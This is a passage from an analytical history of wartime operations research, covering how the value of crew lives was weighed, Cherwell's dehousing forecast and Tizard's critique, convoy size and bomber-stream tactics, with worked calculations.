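| 2 | $1.2 billion | 1,200 |
| 3 | $1.3 billion | 1,500 |
| 4 | $1.8 billion | 900 |

Plan 2 is better than plan 3 because it costs less and kills fewer people. Moving from plan 1 to plan 2 costs $250,000 for each life saved, and moving from plan 2 to plan 4 costs $2 million for each. A general who chooses plan 2 therefore shows that he would pay at least $250,000 to save a crew member, but not $2 million.

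Hirshleifer, Hitch and their colleagues pointed out in 1951 that any choice from the frontier implies an exchange rate of this kind. They thought analysts should try to discover it early, so that designers could use it when deciding what to build. By 1960 Hitch was more cautious. He and Roland McKean, another RAND economist, thought analysts should show the tradeoffs but not try to put a general price on life. They wrote that past decisions, court awards and lost earnings might help with a particular problem, but that none gave a valid figure for all purposes.

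A commander also needs to see the frontier to correct for what a model leaves out. *Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951) leaves it to the responsible executive to add whatever the analysts cannot express in numbers, such as morale and politics. Paxson's team could have said that the Air Force was free to add the crews' lives in the same way. But an officer who receives only the winning configuration out of 400,000 cannot do this, because he does not know which of the others would have saved lives or how much less damage they would have inflicted.

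In 1963 Jack Carlson, a former Air Force fighter pilot, tried to work out the value of a pilot's life from decisions the Air Force had already made. Its manual specified when pilots should eject after a certain failure in the flight controls and when they should try to land. Following the manual would save some pilots but lose more aircraft, and Carlson calculated that the Air Force was valuing a pilot's life at $270,000 or more. He then looked at an escape capsule for the B-58 bomber. The Air Force expected to spend $80 million designing it, and Carlson assumed it would save between one and three lives a year. After allowing for maintenance and the usual cost overruns, he put the minimum value of a life at between $1.17 million and $9 million.

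The Air Force's complaint about the crews in 1950 was convenient, because it counted against an aircraft the generals did not want. But these figures suggest that the concern was genuine, since the Air Force was later willing to lose aircraft and spend a great deal of money to save small numbers of airmen. Carlson thought former pilots in senior posts identified with the men at risk. He also suspected that they might be valuing pilots too highly, in which case higher levels of government ought to review their decisions. Even after everyone had agreed that the value of pilots' lives was not zero, they could still disagree about how high it should be.

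### From lives to small risks

Carlson's supervisor was Thomas Schelling, an economist who had spent more than a year at RAND in the late 1950s, with Hitch as his host. In a 1968 essay, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own", Schelling asked what it was worth to reduce the risk of death slightly for a large number of people, when nobody knew which of them would die. He declined to say what a human life was worth, and he thought the people at risk should decide what the reduction in risk was worth.

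Carlson had come close to this. He had noted that pilots accepted an extra $2,280 a year for work that raised their risk of dying by 2.3 to 4.6 in a thousand. (Banzhaf gives these risks as percentage points but uses them as probabilities in his calculations.) Carlson did not divide the payment by the risk, which would have given between $491,000 and $983,000 per death. He treated hazard pay as a pilot's decision about risk and escape capsules as the Air Force's decision about lives.

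Schelling combined the two, and the result is now called the value of a statistical life. It is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in risk, or accept for a small increase, divided by the change in risk. The economist Kip Viscusi gave Marketplace (2019) the example of 10,000 workers who each receive $1,000 to take a risk that will kill one of them on average. The employer pays

$1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million

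for each expected death. No worker has agreed to die for $10 million. Government agencies around the world now use figures of this kind to decide whether measures such as road improvements and cleaner air are worth their cost.

The method suits road safety better than the bombing study because it relies on small risks, and Paxson's plan would have exposed crews to very large ones. A worker who accepts $1,000 for a one-in-10,000 chance of being killed may well refuse $5 million for an even chance, although the payment per unit of risk is the same. Schelling would also rely on the preferences of the people who might die, but as Banzhaf observes, a general such as Curtis LeMay would hardly have weighted casualties by the preferences of his men.

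Banzhaf argues that the idea grew out of the Air Force's rejection of the bombing study. The records clearly connect the rejection to Hirshleifer's and Hitch's work, but the connection to Schelling is more circumstantial. Schelling was at RAND while Hitch was still using bomber crews as his standard example, but he recalled that Carlson had chosen the dissertation's subject, and Carlson could have encountered the problem in the Air Force.

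### Guns on merchant ships

During the Second World War, an analysis corrected a similar mistake about anti-aircraft guns. Morse and Kimball, who had worked in the US Navy's operations research group, describe how air attacks seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. The obvious answer was to add guns and gunners, and some ships received them. But the guns were expensive and also needed elsewhere, and it soon became clear that a single gun with a hastily trained crew had very little chance of shooting down an attacker.

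For nearly a year, opponents of the guns argued that they were too ineffective to justify their cost, while supporters argued that they made the crews feel safer. Morse and Kimball do not name anyone on either side, so it is impossible to tell whether naval officers, shipowners or scientists held each view. They also do not describe anyone overriding a recommendation.

Analysts eventually examined the reports of attacks that had accumulated in the meantime. Ships had shot down the enemy aircraft in only about 4 per cent of attacks, which seemed to settle the matter against the guns. Then the analysts realised that they were using the wrong measure of effectiveness. The guns were there to protect the ships, so they compared the damage to ships that fired at their attackers with the damage to ships that did not. Both low-level bombers and dive-bombers were considerably less accurate under fire,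 and the guns more than halved a ship's chance of being sunk. If aircraft would otherwise have sunk 20 ships in 100 attacks, guns that shot down only four aircraft would have saved more than ten ships.

According to Morse and Kimball, this finally settled the question in favour of the guns. The new measure was clearly better, and anyone who had opposed the guns because they rarely hit anything could accept it without changing their values. The size of the effect is less certain. Some armed ships did not fire, perhaps because the attack surprised their crews. An aircraft that arrives unnoticed can aim more carefully whether or not the ship is armed, so comparing ships that fired with ships that did not may exaggerate what the guns achieved. The comparison also does not show whether the same guns would have saved more lives or ships elsewhere.

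Counting enemy losses remained a popular way to judge defences. *Inadequacy of Cost Per “Kill” as Measure of Effectiveness* (1957) uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that cost per kill can be misleading when the parts of a defence affect one another. For example, a gun that rarely hits aircraft but forces them to fly higher might make them easier or harder for other weapons to destroy.

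Morse and Kimball also describe anti-torpedo nets, which merchant ships hung from booms along their sides. The nets could stop about 85 per cent of one type of German torpedo and 20 per cent of another. Given how often U-boats carried each type, and that the nets covered only three-quarters of the ship, they should have stopped about 44 per cent of torpedoes. About 600 ships received them, despite some opposition. U-boats later torpedoed 25 of these ships, but only ten were definitely using their nets at the time. The analysts estimated that the nets had saved the equivalent of between three and four ships with their cargoes, at an initial cost of about twice their value. They recommended that no more ships receive nets.

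Morse and Kimball's list of considerations includes money, time, cargo space and the labour needed to make and maintain the nets, but not the sailors. Counting only the initial costs, the programme made a net loss of about the value of one ship and cargo for every ship it saved, so someone willing to pay that much to spare a crew from being sunk could have defended the nets. Maintenance and slower voyages would have raised the cost, and the same money might have saved more sailors if the navy had spent it on escorts.

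## When the model had its facts wrong

Commanders and ministers could also go wrong by accepting advice. On 30 March 1942 Lord Cherwell, a physicist and Winston Churchill's closest scientific adviser, sent the prime minister a short calculation, now known as the "dehousing" paper. It forecast that British bombers could make about a third of the German population homeless by mid-1943, and that this would break the people's spirit. Other scientists soon warned that the forecast was several times too high. The bombing went ahead, and Germany fought on until May 1945.

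### The Butt report

Cherwell knew how inaccurate the bombing was, because he had started the inquiry that exposed it. By 1941 the RAF was fitting its bombers with cameras that took a photograph when the bombs fell. David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant who worked for Cherwell, compared 633 photographs from night raids in June and July with the crews' claims. He reported on 18 August that only one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it.

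Of the aircraft that claimed to have reached the target, two in three came within five miles of it over the French ports, but only one in ten did over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. The proportion was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen under a new moon. These figures overstated the bombers' accuracy, because a circle with a five-mile radius covers 79 square miles, much of which might be farmland, and Butt left out aircraft that had never claimed to reach the target.

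Most crews had only a rough idea of where they were. According to the Air Ministry history, Bomber Command's research section studied navigators' logs from 178 sorties in 1941. On 61 per cent of those sorties, the navigator never fixed the aircraft's position.

Senior RAF officers replied that Butt's statistics were faulty. In September the Air Staff, which planned the RAF's operations, worked out from the damage to British cities that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, argued that such a force could win the war in six months. Churchill doubted it, and the Air Staff then claimed only that bombing would weaken Germany enough for an army to land.

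On 14 February 1942 the Air Staff ordered Bomber Command to concentrate on attacking the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. Portal added a note the next day to make sure crews aimed at built-up areas, even where the target list mentioned a dockyard or an aircraft factory.

### Cherwell's calculation

Cherwell wrote his paper six weeks later. He began with German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other places, where one ton of bombs on a built-up area had demolished 20 to 40 dwellings and made 100 to 200 people homeless. A British bomber would fly, on average, about 14 operations in its lifetime, carrying about three tons of bombs each time, or roughly 40 tons in all. If all those bombs fell on built-up areas, they would make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless.

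Cherwell expected the factories to produce 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. About 22 million Germans lived in 58 towns of more than 100,000 people. If half the bombs hit those towns, the total would be

10,000 bombers × 40 tons × ½ = 200,000 tons.

If each ton of bombs made 100 to 200 people homeless, 200,000 tons would make 20 to 40 million people homeless. Cherwell concluded that most of the 22 million people in Germany's 58 largest towns would lose their homes.

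This assumes the last ton dropped on a town would do as much damage as the first, although many later bombs would fall on ruins. If the bombs instead fell at random across the towns, the share of people who kept their homes would be about e^(−x), where x is the simple count of people made homeless divided by the number of inhabitants. Cherwell's 200,000 tons would then make 13 to 18 million people homeless. That is still a majority, so his conclusion about housing could have held despite this mistake.

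The argument that destroying houses would break morale was much weaker. Cherwell wrote that people seemed to mind losing their house more than having "their friends or even relatives killed". Hull had shown signs of strain after losing a tenth of its houses, and he expected bombing to do ten times as much harm to each German town. But the strain in Hull could not show what people would do if they lost nearly all their houses, or whether a government like Hitler's would surrender as a result.

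The evidence from Britain was also still incomplete. *Quantitative study of the total effects of air-raids* (1942), which concentrates on Birmingham and Hull, is dated 8 April, nine days after Cherwell's paper. If he relied on this analysis, he used it before it was finished.

### The objections

Sir Henry Tizard, who had helped to bring scientists into air defence before the war, checked the figures. The official programme was for 8,115 bombers, after allowing for aircraft promised to Coastal Command. Factories usually delivered no more than 85 per cent of what they promised, so he expected about 7,000.

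Tizard also objected to counting all 14 operations for every bomber. If every bomber built by mid-1943 had flown all its operations by then, every one would also have been shot down or wrecked. Bomber Command would be no stronger than at the start of the period, which he called "quite unthinkable". For the force to grow, many of the new aircraft had to be still flying in mid-1943, and these would not yet have dropped their 40 tons. He concluded that the command could drop only half as many bombs as Cherwell had estimated.

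Tizard thought it unsafe to assume that more than a quarter of the bombs would hit their targets. Gee, the new radio navigation aid, had a limited range, and the Germans would eventually jam it.

| | Cherwell | Tizard |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers delivered by mid-1943 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Tons of bombs carried | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Share landing on built-up areas | 50% | 25% |
| Tons landing on built-up areas | 200,000 | 50,000 |
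| People homeless, if bombs fall at random | 13–18 million | 4.5–8 million |

The last row applies Cherwell's rate of 100 to 200 people per ton to both forecasts, with the correction for bombs that fall on ruins. A fourfold error in tonnage becomes a two- or threefold error in the number of people made homeless.

Tizard was closer on accuracy. According to the Air Ministry history, the share of aircraft sent to inland German towns outside the Ruhr that attacked the target area was 23 per cent before Gee and 29 per cent in its first five months. For coastal towns, it rose from 33 to 44 per cent. By the end of the war, with better equipment and weaker defences, 95 per cent of bombs landed within three miles of the aiming point. Cherwell's 50 per cent was therefore eventually attainable, but his forecast depended on reaching it in 1942.

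In a minute to Lord Cherwell on 20 April 1942, Henry Tizard concluded that the policy could not be decisive before mid-1943. Blackett, then at the Admiralty, thought Cherwell's estimate was six times too high.

The Air Staff's own figures supported Tizard's conclusion. Baker, the Air Staff's director of bomber operations, agreed in *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42* (1942) that 250,000 tons of bombs would be enough to do decisive damage. If he meant tons landing on towns, Tizard was forecasting a fifth of what was needed.

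### Why the government went ahead

Cherwell hardly defended his arithmetic. He told Tizard that he had meant only to show that bombers could do great damage, and that he had used the round figure of 10,000 partly to save Churchill from doing calculations. He maintained that even a campaign on Tizard's low figures would be catastrophic for Germany (Cherwell, 1942, *Letter, Lord Cherwell to Henry Tizard, 22/4/42*).

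Tizard agreed that the bombing would be very damaging. He told Sir Archibald Sinclair, the minister responsible for the RAF, that he did not "disagree fundamentally with the bombing policy". But he thought it would be decisive only with a much larger force. He also thought that while Britain was building that force, it might lose the war in other ways, particularly at sea, where the navy wanted more long-range aircraft.

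Sinclair and Portal called Cherwell's calculation "simple, clear and convincing", but they told Churchill that it would hold only if the factories delivered the bombers, the bombers survived 13 or 14 operations each, half the bombs found their targets, and nobody diverted the force to other work. The government therefore knew which assumptions mattered, and two weeks later Tizard gave it reasons to doubt all of them.

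The government asked a judge, Mr Justice Singleton, to assess what bombing could achieve. In May he reported that he could not determine how badly the German raids had affected British production or morale, so he had nothing to measure the British campaign against. The head of the navy quoted the report to argue for moving aircraft to the war at sea, and Portal answered that it proved nothing.

With the experts divided, the existing policy continued. The Air Staff believed that abandoning it would disrupt the whole war production programme. Britain also had few other ways to attack Germany or help the Soviet Union in 1942, and Churchill listened to Cherwell far more than to Tizard.

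### Did the arithmetic matter?

The best-known account of the dispute comes from C. P. Snow, a novelist and wartime civil servant, who described it in lectures in 1960. *Massacre by miscalculation* (Wilkie, 1994) retells Snow's version and concludes that hundreds of thousands of German civilians died because of an Oxford professor's arithmetic error.

Cherwell was defending a policy that the RAF had already chosen. The order to attack built-up areas came six weeks before his paper, and the Air Staff had made the same kind of calculation the previous September.

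Snow also recalled everyone agreeing that if Tizard and Blackett were right, the offensive was not worth concentrating on. But in his letter, Cherwell accepted Tizard's figures for the sake of argument and still backed the campaign. Snow misremembered Cherwell's paper as a plan to destroy half the houses in every town of more than 50,000 people. He also remembered Tizard saying that the estimate was five times too high, although the figures in Tizard's minute of 20 April work out to four times.

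Even so, the paper probably had some influence. It arrived when Parliament and the navy were questioning whether heavy bombers should get so large a share of Britain's resources, and it gave Churchill a simple reason to keep supplying them. *The area bombing of Germany in World War II* (2017) argues that misapplied operational research helped to validate the campaign, a claim that is easier to defend than Snow's. Without the paper, Britain would probably still have bombed German towns, perhaps with a somewhat smaller force.

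According to Snow, a post-war survey found that Cherwell's estimate had been ten times too high. Wilkie does not identify the survey, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey alone produced some two hundred reports, so the factor of ten is hard to check. It could refer to tons, houses or people. It is clearer that the bombing had little effect on German war production or morale by the end of 1942, and Germany did not collapse in 1943. Tizard was right about the timetable, though he too underestimated how much bombing the Germans would endure.

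The main problem was Cherwell's model, which had the wrong number of bombers, the wrong accuracy and probably the wrong effect on morale. He conceded some of this when Tizard pointed it out. Anyone who backed the campaign because they expected it to break Germany by mid-1943 was wrong to accept the forecast. Seeing this did not require hindsight, because the objection was available in April 1942.

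Bomber Command's research section did not have enough detailed information to work out the force needed to destroy a particular target until the beginning of 1944, and it extended the method to whole towns only late that year. Cherwell had tried to make this calculation for 58 towns in 1942. Like the kill ratios in RAND's bombing study, his figures looked precise, but nobody yet knew how to measure what they described.

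### Did experience keep crews alive?

The research section also produced advice that later evidence contradicted. Its 1942 study of missing Halifax pilots linked longer survival to more introductory trips. Nos. 4 and 5 Groups then asked for further reports, and the section again named inexperience as the major cause of losses. Dyson later compared crews on the same raids and found that inexperience had no such effect.

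The two results differ partly because they come from different periods. 429sqn.ca's *Opinions from inside the Operational Research Section of Bomber Command* reproduces passages from Dyson's 1979 memoir, *Disturbing the Universe*. In them, he accepts that experienced crews had survived better in the early years of the war, but says this advantage had disappeared by 1944. His 2006 article leaves out the early advantage, which makes the command's belief look more foolish than it was.

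Such a change is plausible. In 1942 a crew could learn to stay on course, avoid searchlights and watch for a fighter coming up behind. From the summer of 1943 German fighters increasingly hunted freely among the bombers, and many attacked unseen, which left crews little chance to use their experience.

Dyson's comparison avoided the bias that comes from studying only missing pilots, but it could still have missed a benefit from experience. If squadrons gave their best crews the most dangerous jobs on a raid, such as arriving first to mark the target, experience could have protected those crews without making their loss rate lower than that of other crews.

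Dyson's figures also have a bias in the other direction. Suppose that half of all new crews have a 2 per cent chance of being lost on each operation and the other half a 6 per cent chance, because some crews are better. The average for new crews is 4 per cent. After ten operations, more of the weaker crews have been lost, and the average for the survivors is 3.6 per cent, although nobody has learned anything. Experienced crews should therefore have looked slightly safer even if experience was worthless, which makes Dyson's result more striking.

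His test might still have missed a worthwhile benefit. With 5,000 sorties by each kind of crew and an average loss rate of 4 per cent, chance alone would typically shift the difference between their loss rates by about 0.4 percentage points, so a real difference of half a point would be easy to miss. Yet cutting the loss rate from 4.25 to 3.75 per cent would raise a crew's chance of surviving a tour of 30 operations from 27 to 32 per cent.

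A commander in early 1943 could reasonably think that inexperience was killing crews, and more training was a sensible precaution. By 1944 the same commander should have believed Dyson's result over the older study, at least enough to doubt that experience made a large difference.

The question mattered because some of the additional training was dangerous. Halifax pilots now flew two or three operations as second pilots, and two more laying mines, before they captained an aircraft against a main target. If the trips as second pilot carried the usual 4 per cent risk, between 8 and 12 per cent of new pilots would be lost on them. These trips were worthwhile only if the survivors became considerably safer or bombed considerably better.

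The command had a motive for rejecting Dyson's finding because it threatened morale. Crews were told that their chances would improve after the first few operations, and believing this helped them carry on when only about a quarter would finish a tour. Commanders could have kept encouraging the crews while privately accepting the finding and looking for its cause. Dyson blames the research section, and himself in particular, for not taking the finding seriously enough.

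Other conclusions went out of date even faster. Late in the war, the research teams at Bomber Command's headquarters noted the "complete failure" of German ground control during recent operations. According to the Government of Canada's official history, casualties on a subsequent raid against Bochum were entirely at odds with this assessment. The teams may have described the earlier raids correctly, but it was a mistake to expect the next one to be like them.

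### The guns nobody was looking for

One reason experience no longer helped was a weapon that the analysts were slow to recognise. From August 1943 some German night fighters carried cannon that pointed steeply upwards, an arrangement called *Schräge Musik*. The pilot flew underneath a bomber, where its gunners could not see him, and fired into it.

Dyson gave conflicting accounts of what the research section knew. In the 1979 memoir, he writes that it had a theory called "Upward-Firing Guns" to explain why experience no longer improved crews' chances of survival. But in *Failure to provide defence for pilots*, an interview recorded in 1998, he says that the section discovered the guns only after the war, and calls this "our own stupidity".

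Wartime documents show that Bomber Command found out earlier than that, so its failure was a delay of most of a year. Its report on enemy tactics for January 1944 described four attacks from almost directly below. By July 1944 it had an accurate description of the guns and tentatively estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of fighters carried them. Dyson may not have seen these reports, since other people in the section studied damage to aircraft.

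The section's method of collecting data made the delay more likely. The section had designed a form with diagrams on which squadrons marked the damage to each bomber, and from February 1943 engineers inspected the aircraft. But they could inspect only bombers that came back, so a weapon that nearly always destroyed its target would leave few traces in these records.

When headquarters had old damage reports re-examined in August 1944, they suggested that the Germans had been using the guns since January, in about 10 per cent of the fighter attacks that bombers had survived. The share of losses could have been much higher. Suppose that an attack from below destroys the bomber 80 per cent of the time and an ordinary attack 40 per cent of the time:

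| | From below | Ordinary | From below, as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 250 | 750 | 25% |
| Bombers that return damaged | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| Bombers lost | 200 | 300 | 40% |

In this invented example, an analyst who looked only at returning aircraft would think the guns were a minor threat, even though they caused two-fifths of the losses.

The section did have some evidence from lost bombers. Reuben Smeed, Dyson's superior, interviewed airmen who had been shot down over occupied countries and made their way back to Britain. They were only about 1 per cent of those shot down, but most told him they had seen no fighter before cannon fire tore their aircraft apart. Dyson thinks these accounts, together with his own result about experience, should have led the section to discover the guns in time to counter them.

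The clues were good, but they also fit an attack from behind and slightly below by an unseen fighter with ordinary guns. It is also uncertain how many lives an earlier discovery would have saved. Damage from upward-firing guns increased considerably in late 1944 and early 1945, after Bomber Command had learned what was causing it.

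## When the commander was mistaken

At the start of 1943 the British Admiralty believed that merchant ships were safest crossing the Atlantic in convoys of about 40. The navy's records showed that larger convoys were safer. When its scientists pointed this out, the Admiralty argued for a few weeks and then changed its orders. Bomber Command took longer to abandon a tactic that had stopped working, and the American commander in Vietnam never accepted that his strategy could not succeed.

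### Why large convoys were safer

A convoy is a group of merchant ships sailing together, usually with warships as escorts. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website that draws on Blackett's recollections, the Admiralty considered 40 ships about the best size and did not allow more than 60. A convoy of N merchant ships was supposed to have at least 3 + N/10 escorts, though nobody seemed to know where this rule came from.

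The rule made little sense if large convoys were more dangerous. Three convoys of 20 ships would have five escorts each, or 15 altogether, but a single convoy of 60 would have only nine.

After heavy losses in the autumn of 1942, Blackett's group at the Admiralty looked for a remedy the navy could apply quickly. From two years of records, it found that convoys of fewer than 40 ships (32 on average) had lost 2.5 per cent of their ships, while larger convoys (54 on average) had lost 1.1 per cent. A small convoy therefore lost about 0.8 of a ship per crossing and a large one about 0.6. Lloyd notes that two other scientists in the group carried out the study, though Blackett usually gets the credit.

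The group divided the danger to a merchant ship into three parts. A U-boat had to sight the convoy, get past the escorts and then hit that particular ship. The chance of a sighting was nearly the same for large and small convoys. The chance of getting past the escorts depended on how many there were per mile of the convoy's perimeter. Once inside, a U-boat had more targets than it could attack, so it sank about the same number of ships whatever the convoy's size.

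If ships keep the same spacing, the area they cover grows in proportion to their number, n, but the length of the edge grows only with √n. Four times as many ships have an edge only twice as long. If they also have four times as many escorts, there are twice as many for each mile. For E escorts, the density is proportional to

E / √n.

The navy's rule happened to keep this density almost constant, at 5/√20 = 1.12 for a convoy of 20 and 9/√60 = 1.16 for a convoy of 60. A U-boat should therefore have found both convoys about equally hard to enter and sunk about as many ships in each. That would make a ship in the larger convoy three times as safe.

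By the same reasoning, if convoys of 32 lost 2.5 per cent of their ships, convoys of 54 should have lost about 1.4 per cent. They actually lost 1.1 per cent. Luck may account for the difference, or the larger convoys may have had better routes or faster ships. The advantage of size was probably somewhat smaller than the records suggest.

*Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a US Navy analysis of the campaign, examines the chance of a sighting in more detail. U-boats often found ships by their smoke, which was visible from much farther away than the ships themselves, and in a large convoy at least one ship was usually smoking. Using plausible figures, the analysts estimated average sighting ranges of 6 miles for a lone ship, 11 for a convoy of eight and 23 for a convoy of 64. A U-boat searching the ocean covers a strip whose width is proportional to this range, so the expected number of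 sightings is proportional to the range multiplied by the number of groups at sea:

| How 64 ships sail | Groups | Sighting range (miles) | Groups × range | Sightings compared with lone ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 64 | 6 | 384 | 100% |
| Eight convoys of eight | 8 | 11 | 88 | 23% |
| One convoy of 64 | 1 | 23 | 23 | 6% |

A larger convoy gave a U-boat more targets only up to a point, because a torpedo fired from the side could cross just three or four columns of ships before it ran out of power. Adding columns beyond that did not produce more hits.

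The American analysts also studied 114 convoys that crossed the western Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. Convoys of 10 to 29 ships lost about one ship on average, as did convoys of 50 to 69, and the number of escorts hardly varied. A ship in one of the largest convoys was therefore about a third as likely to be sunk as a ship in one of the smallest. Some of the same convoys probably appear in the British records, so the American results are not fully independent confirmation, and the analysts warned that there were too few sinkings to be conclusive.

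American attacks on Japanese shipping provide a separate check. In the records, US submarines sank 23 per cent of lone ships and an average of 1.1 ships from each convoy of 15 to 20. The number sunk did rise with size among these smaller convoys, but the risk to each ship fell to about 6 per cent.

### A few weeks of argument

Blackett's paper on convoy protection is dated February 1943. According to Weapons and Warfare, new orders followed that spring after "some weeks of earnest argument", and convoys of up to 100 ships were soon crossing the Atlantic. The navy accepted the advice after a short delay. Its more serious mistake was limiting the size of convoys for more than three years of war without checking whether the limit saved ships.

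Some caution was reasonable if the scientists could not yet explain their result. McCue writes that another analyst worked out the geometric explanation only after Blackett had made his recommendation, but the account in Weapons and Warfare puts it before the new orders. Blackett was cautious too, and before recommending the change he asked himself which size of convoy he would choose if his own children had to sail to America.

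Keeping convoys small was a commander's error, because the Admiralty wanted fewer sinkings and changed its policy when it saw how to get them. It would have been a disagreement about values if an officer had accepted more sinkings overall to avoid a single catastrophe. But small convoys did not reduce that risk, since large convoys lost no more ships per crossing than small ones.

There were better arguments against very large convoys: they crowded the ports, and ships had to wait longer for the next convoy to sail. In an American example, a ship spends 10 days at sea and 15 in port when convoys have 30 ships, but 20 in port when they have 90. The whole cycle then takes a fifth longer, and the fleet delivers a sixth less cargo. At loss rates like those in the British study, the ships saved would take about nine months to restore the fleet's carrying capacity, although fewer sailors would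 die in the meantime.

The advantage of larger convoys also depended on how U-boats attacked. Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025), in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, consider what would have happened if U-boats had stayed outside the escorts and fired at the convoy as a whole. A convoy with four times as many ships is twice as deep, so a torpedo crossing it is about twice as likely to hit something. The navy had studied this kind of attack in September 1940 and estimated that 70 to 95 per cent of torpedoes fired at a 45-ship convoy might hit, depending on the angle. But U-boat captains continued to attack individually at close range, so the scientists' advice was right for the attacks Britain faced.

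McCue says that convoy losses fell dramatically after the change. Larger convoys can explain only part of the fall. Lloyd and colleagues point out that the Allies had also been improving their escorts, weapons, training and air cover, and that in May 1943 they sank 42 U-boats.

### Admiral King and the coastal convoys

Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the US Fleet, has been blamed much more harshly than the Admiralty. U-boats reached the American east coast in January 1942 and found merchant ships sailing alone. King thought a convoy with too few escorts was worse than none, because it gathered the targets in one place. Regular coastal convoys did not start until May. *Ocean Convoys*, a US Navy administrative history, dates their full deployment to that summer. Enemy action destroyed 7.7 million tons of Allied shipping worldwide in 1942, and about 70 per cent of it was sailing independently.

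The navy's operational research group was only just starting work, so King was not rejecting a scientific recommendation. His defenders, including the historian Clay Blair, argue that he had few escorts and needed them for troopships. He accepted convoys in principle, and in June 1942 he told General George Marshall, the head of the army, that escorting ships was the only promising way to defeat the U-boats.

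In the American zone in early 1942, U-boats sank about 4 per cent of convoyed ships a month and 20 per cent of those sailing alone. This comparison doesn't settle whether King was right, because he was worried about convoys with weak escorts. The American analysts' estimates allow a rough test of the extreme case, a convoy with no escorts. Putting ships into convoys of 30 would cut how often U-boats sighted them to a tenth, but each salvo of torpedoes would sink about twice as many ships. Ships would therefore be safer in the convoy unless the U-boat could fire about five salvoes at it. A typical U-boat carried enough torpedoes to fire three salvoes from its bow tubes.

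For a convoy of eight, however, sightings fall only to a quarter, and two salvoes would cancel the advantage. Coastal convoys were usually smaller than Atlantic ones, so King's fear was reasonable if he was thinking of a handful of ships with almost no protection. But it was a poor reason to let ships sail alone if he could have formed larger convoys, particularly since even a weak escort could force a U-boat to dive.

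Convoys also delayed cargo. In a sample of American coastal shipping from June 1943, convoyed ships carried only 69 per cent of what they could have carried sailing alone. The analysts combined this with the monthly loss rates and found that independent ships would deliver more cargo in total for the first six or seven months. After that, so many would have sunk that convoys would be ahead. Independent sailing could make sense in a short war if cargo was all that mattered, but nobody in early 1942 had good reason to expect one. This calculation, like RAND's bombing study, also gives no weight to the crews.

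### The bomber stream

Bombers over Germany also gained from staying together. Until the summer of 1943, controllers on the ground used radar to guide German night fighters towards individual bombers. A controller could manage only a few interceptions an hour, so bombers crossing his area together overwhelmed him. Soon after it opened in September 1941, Bomber Command's research section advised sending at least 50 bombers an hour over the target on dark nights and 80 under a high moon. Headquarters ordered such raids "with some trepidation", according to the Air Ministry history. By the end of the war the bombers were flying ten times closer together, partly because the section had shown that few would collide.

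In July 1943 the RAF began dropping Window, strips of foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes. The controllers could no longer pick out individual bombers, so they sent their fighters to the target, and later into the stream of bombers on its way there, to find bombers on their own. The section responded by recommending an even denser attack of 30 bombers a minute. It also found that raids lasting more than 35 minutes had higher loss rates than shorter ones.

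By early 1944 German fighters were joining the bomber stream and shooting down more and more aircraft. Some officers wanted to spread the bombers out. The section objected that this would make them easy targets for fighters guided from the ground, as they had been before Window. It proposed instead sending several small, tightly packed forces to different targets. It also wanted more diversionary raids and radio jamming, and it asked headquarters to stop marking the route with flares, which probably helped the Germans more than the bombers.

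Headquarters waited for heavy losses before changing its tactics. This was understandable, because concentration had worked for two years and the scientists still defended it, although they now wanted several compact streams instead of one. But waiting to confirm that the old tactics had failed meant losing more aircraft. On 19 February 1944 headquarters sent 823 bombers to Leipzig and lost 78.

Bomber Command failed to follow its new instructions on the Berlin raid of 24 March, two days after they were issued, as well as at Nuremberg. It lost 72 of the 811 aircraft it sent to Berlin, or 8.9 per cent. The loss rate at Nuremberg six nights later was 11.9 per cent. According to the Air Ministry history, the loss rate declined steadily apart from these two attacks.

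If both raids had lost 4 per cent of their aircraft, Bomber Command would have lost 64 bombers instead of 167. But the old tactics accounted for only part of the difference. On the Berlin raid, strong winds scattered the bombers and blew many over heavily defended areas, where anti-aircraft guns probably shot down about 50 of the 72 bombers lost. Dividing the force to confuse the fighters would not have prevented most of those losses. Nuremberg is better evidence for the scientists, because fighters shot down most of the bombers lost there. The bombers flew a long, straight route in moonlight, close to beacons where the fighters were assembling.

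The later fall in the loss rate is also a poor measure of the new tactics. In April Bomber Command turned much of its effort to railways in France and Belgium to prepare for the invasion. These targets were closer and generally less well defended. If raids on Germany kept losing 5 per cent of their aircraft, but half of all sorties went to the railway targets and lost 1.5 per cent, the overall rate would fall to 3.25 per cent with no benefit from the new tactics.

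On the night of 26 April, for example, Bomber Command sent its main forces to three places:

| Target | Aircraft sent | Lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villeneuve-Saint-Georges (French railway yards) | 217 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Essen | 493 | 7 | 1.4% |
| Schweinfurt | 226 | 21 | 9.3% |
| Total | 936 | 29 | 3.1% |

The force sent to Schweinfurt suffered a higher loss rate than the Berlin raid, although the total seems to favor dividing the bombers. German controllers could do serious damage to one force without finding them all.

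Raids on similar targets at about the same time provide a fairer comparison. On 24 February, five nights after Leipzig, the command attacked Schweinfurt in two waves two hours apart and lost 33 of 734 aircraft. The first wave lost twice as many as the second, as the scientists would have expected if the fighters were refuelling when the second arrived. But the command lost only 22 of 846 aircraft in a single large attack on Frankfurt on 18 March. Losses varied so much from night to night that a few good raids prove little. Headquarters also made the change after an unusually bad period, so losses would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

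The new tactics probably saved aircraft, but they may not explain most of the fall in losses. The Air Ministry history itself says that they reached their full value only after the invasion, when large-scale jamming became possible. By then the Allies were also capturing the territory from which German radar had given early warning of raids. Harris and the scientists both wanted to lose fewer bombers, and he eventually accepted their plan. His error was to assume the old tactic was safe until proven otherwise, although he was losing aircraft with it.

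### Attrition in Vietnam

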